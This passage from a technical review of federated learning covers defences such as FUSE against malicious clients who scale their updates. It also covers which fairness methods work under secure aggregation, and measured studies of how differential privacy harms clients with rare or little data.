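A server with some trusted data can judge updates by more than how unusual they are. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies q-FFL when clients multiply their updates by F_k(w)^q before sending them. The server then can't tell from an update's size whether it came from an honest client with a high loss or from an attacker who scaled it up. The earlier method H-nobs rejects large updates. In tests on four datasets, it rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses, who are the clients q-FFL is meant to help.

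FUSE filters updates by their composition. Under pure label skew, an honest client's one-step update is a mixture of the updates that each class would produce alone. With q = 1, a client with 80% cats, 20% dogs and a loss of 2 sends 1.6 times the cat update plus 0.4 times the dog update. These coefficients are never negative and sum to the client's loss to the power q. The server estimates each class's update from 20 labelled examples per class. It first rejects updates whose coefficients have an implausibly large sum, then those that fit no such mixture.

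Sun and colleagues tested FUSE against seven attacks, with ten honest clients and four malicious ones in each round. FUSE rejected 0% to 10% of the high-loss honest updates and 86% to 99.8% of the malicious ones. On CIFAR-10, under the most damaging attack, the worst-served tenth of clients had 63.6% accuracy with FUSE and 30.5% with the best competing method.

This is the strongest evidence so far that one shared model can serve both aims, but it depends on the assumptions. The guarantees don't cover honest clients whose images of a class look different from other clients' images of it, such as a hospital with an unusual scanner. An attacker can also imitate a plausible mixture, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%. On a news dataset, one attack led FUSE to reject 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones. If the server expects four attackers when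 there are none, it rejects honest clients.

Rance and Svoboda tried a simpler check, in which the server rejects any client whose model makes accuracy less equal across known groups. This stopped their attack on CIFAR-10 almost completely. In a second toy task, however, it rejected an honest client with rare data, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. That client's updates made the model less fair at first, but they were needed to train a fairer one.

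*FedTilt* (2025) reduces the weight of outlying examples within each client while keeping losses similar between clients. In a demonstration with two clients, both had high accuracy despite the outliers. The method does not address clients that send false updates, and some of the examples it gives less weight may be rare but correct.

### Fairness when the server sees only sums

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without learning any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. These random masks make each update look random but cancel in the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out that FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates and the total number of examples.

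For the five clients above, the server would learn only that the updates add up to 9.8. It could compute the mean, 1.96, but not the median, and it couldn't tell that one client had sent 6.0. *CQSA* (2026) notes that this makes corrupted clients harder to detect. Secure aggregation therefore rules out most robust averaging in its usual form, but many fairness methods need only sums.

| Method | What the server needs | Are sums enough? |
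|---|---|---|
| Equal client weights | Sum of the models and number of clients | Yes |
| q-FedAvg | Sums of the scaled changes and of the terms in the denominator | Yes |
| FairLoss, EAGLE | As for FedAvg, plus the sum of the losses or loss gaps | Yes, if clients compute their own weights |
| FOCUS | For each group, the weighted sum of the models and the sum of the weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, Ditto | The same as FedAvg | Yes |
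| Minimax training (AFL) | Each client's loss | No, but the updates can stay hidden |
| FedFV, FedMGDA+ | Comparisons between individual updates | No |

The server can also use sums to measure how unequal a model's accuracy is between clients. If each client reports its accuracy and the square of its accuracy, the two totals give the standard deviation. To estimate the worst-10% accuracy, each client could add 1 to the count for one of twenty accuracy bands, and the server would learn how many clients are in each band but not which ones. Both methods rely on clients to report honestly, and hidden reports are harder to check.

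### Why differential privacy costs rare clients most

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but not what the finished model reveals about the people behind them. Differential privacy limits that. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

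A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Differential privacy can protect whole clients instead of individual records. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) describes the usual federated version, DP-FedAvg. DP-FedAvg clips each client's update to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum, in proportion to that maximum.

Clipping removes the main way an unusual client can influence the average, which is through a large gradient. At the FedAvg solution for the ten clients, the tenth balances the other nine with a gradient of size 1.8 against their 0.2 each. A limit of 1 clips only the tenth client's gradient. The model then settles where 9 × 2w = 1, at w = 0.056, and the tenth client's loss rises from 0.81 to 0.89.

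The noise then affects rare patterns more than common ones. Suppose the noise in the sum of the clients' updates has a standard deviation of 1. If 1,000 clients each move a parameter by 0.01, their total of 10 is easy to see. If only ten clients have data that moves another parameter by the same amount, their total is 0.1, and the noise hides it.

### Measured effects of privacy

Rance and Svoboda trained an income model on census data split at random among ten clients, using a weak form of DP-FedAvg. Without any attack, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data widened by 52 points, and overall accuracy fell from 84.8% to 75.7%. This is an extreme case. About three quarters of the people in the dataset earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicted this for everyone would score about as well.

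The effect was smaller but easier to interpret in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), which measured disparities between demographic groups. As privacy rose from none to ε = 0.05, the average disparity within clients grew from 0.019 to 0.076, and the disparity across all clients grew from 0.015 to 0.072. Average accuracy barely changed, staying between 81% and 82%. These models were trained with a method that enforces fairness, and even at the strongest privacy setting their disparities were far below FedAvg's, which were 0.287 within clients and 0.215 across all clients.

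*Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) measured the effects of clipping and noise separately, using a version of FEMNIST with an under-represented group. Clipping raised the accuracy gap between groups from 13 to almost 17 points. Adding noise for ε = 2 raised it to more than 40, and overall accuracy fell from 94% to 81%.

Small clients face a further problem when each client has to protect its own records. Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026), in *HIV-PrivFed*, treated 13 European cities as clients and predicted HIV risk from a questionnaire. When a client has few records, each record is used in a larger share of the training steps, so the same amount of privacy noise protects it less. At one noise level, the privacy loss ε was 93 for the smallest client, which had 59 records. It would have been 20 with 1,000 records and 5 with 10,000.

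To reach ε = 8 for that client, Rahman and colleagues had to add so much noise that the shared model was no better than models trained only on local data. It ranked a random positive person above a random negative one 55% of the time, compared with 57% for the local models and 63% for a shared model without privacy protection. They detected no effect of privacy on the gaps between cities, but some cities had as few as four positive people in the test data, so they could have detected only a very large effect.

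### Combining privacy with fairness

Fairness methods that rely on client losses also use up some of the privacy budget, because a loss reveals something about the client's data. *FedFDP* (Ling, Fu and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to both the losses and the gradients. It weights gradients as FairLoss does, but separately for each example, and then clips the result. Once a weighted gradient reaches the clipping limit, extra weight makes no difference, so the limit has to be high enough for λ to have an effect.

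Ling and colleagues tested FedFDP on ten clients with strong label skew, at ε = 3.52. On CIFAR-10, q-FFL was slightly more accurate than FedAvg without privacy (63.3% against 62.0%), but with privacy it was less accurate (48.5% against 52.6%), and FedFDP reached 54.2%. They also report the lowest variance of client losses for FedFDP, but this is weak evidence of fairness, because the variances with privacy run into the billions and a few extremely confident mistakes probably determine them.

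Other remedies change the clipping limit. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a method that sets a higher limit for groups that lose more from clipping. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adjusts the limit during training but never lets it fall below a minimum. This method clearly improved accuracy on the worst-performing class, especially when the privacy requirement was not too strict, though the experiments did not use federated learning.

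Personalization also helps here, if the personal part never leaves the client. Li, Hu and colleagues point out that Ditto uses the same privacy budget as training the shared model alone. Clustering is harder to reconcile with privacy, because a client in a small group has a large influence on that group's model, and hiding that influence takes more noise. In *Differentially Private Federated Clustering with Random Rebalancing* (2025), a private version of the clustering method IFCA did worse than a single private model at some privacy levels. The paper's remedy is to move randomly chosen clients into groups that are too small, which reduces the noise but puts some clients in the wrong group. *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (2024) reports that better clustering can reduce the uneven harm that privacy protection does to clients, but it leaves the problem of clients with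 little data to future work.

The conflict is smallest in very large federations, where the same noise is spread over many more clients. The 2021 FEMNIST study recalculated the noise for populations 100 and 1,000 times as large. Private training still left a gap of more than 15 points between groups. Adding a fairness constraint cut that gap by more than half, but lowered accuracy by about five points in the smaller population and two in the larger.
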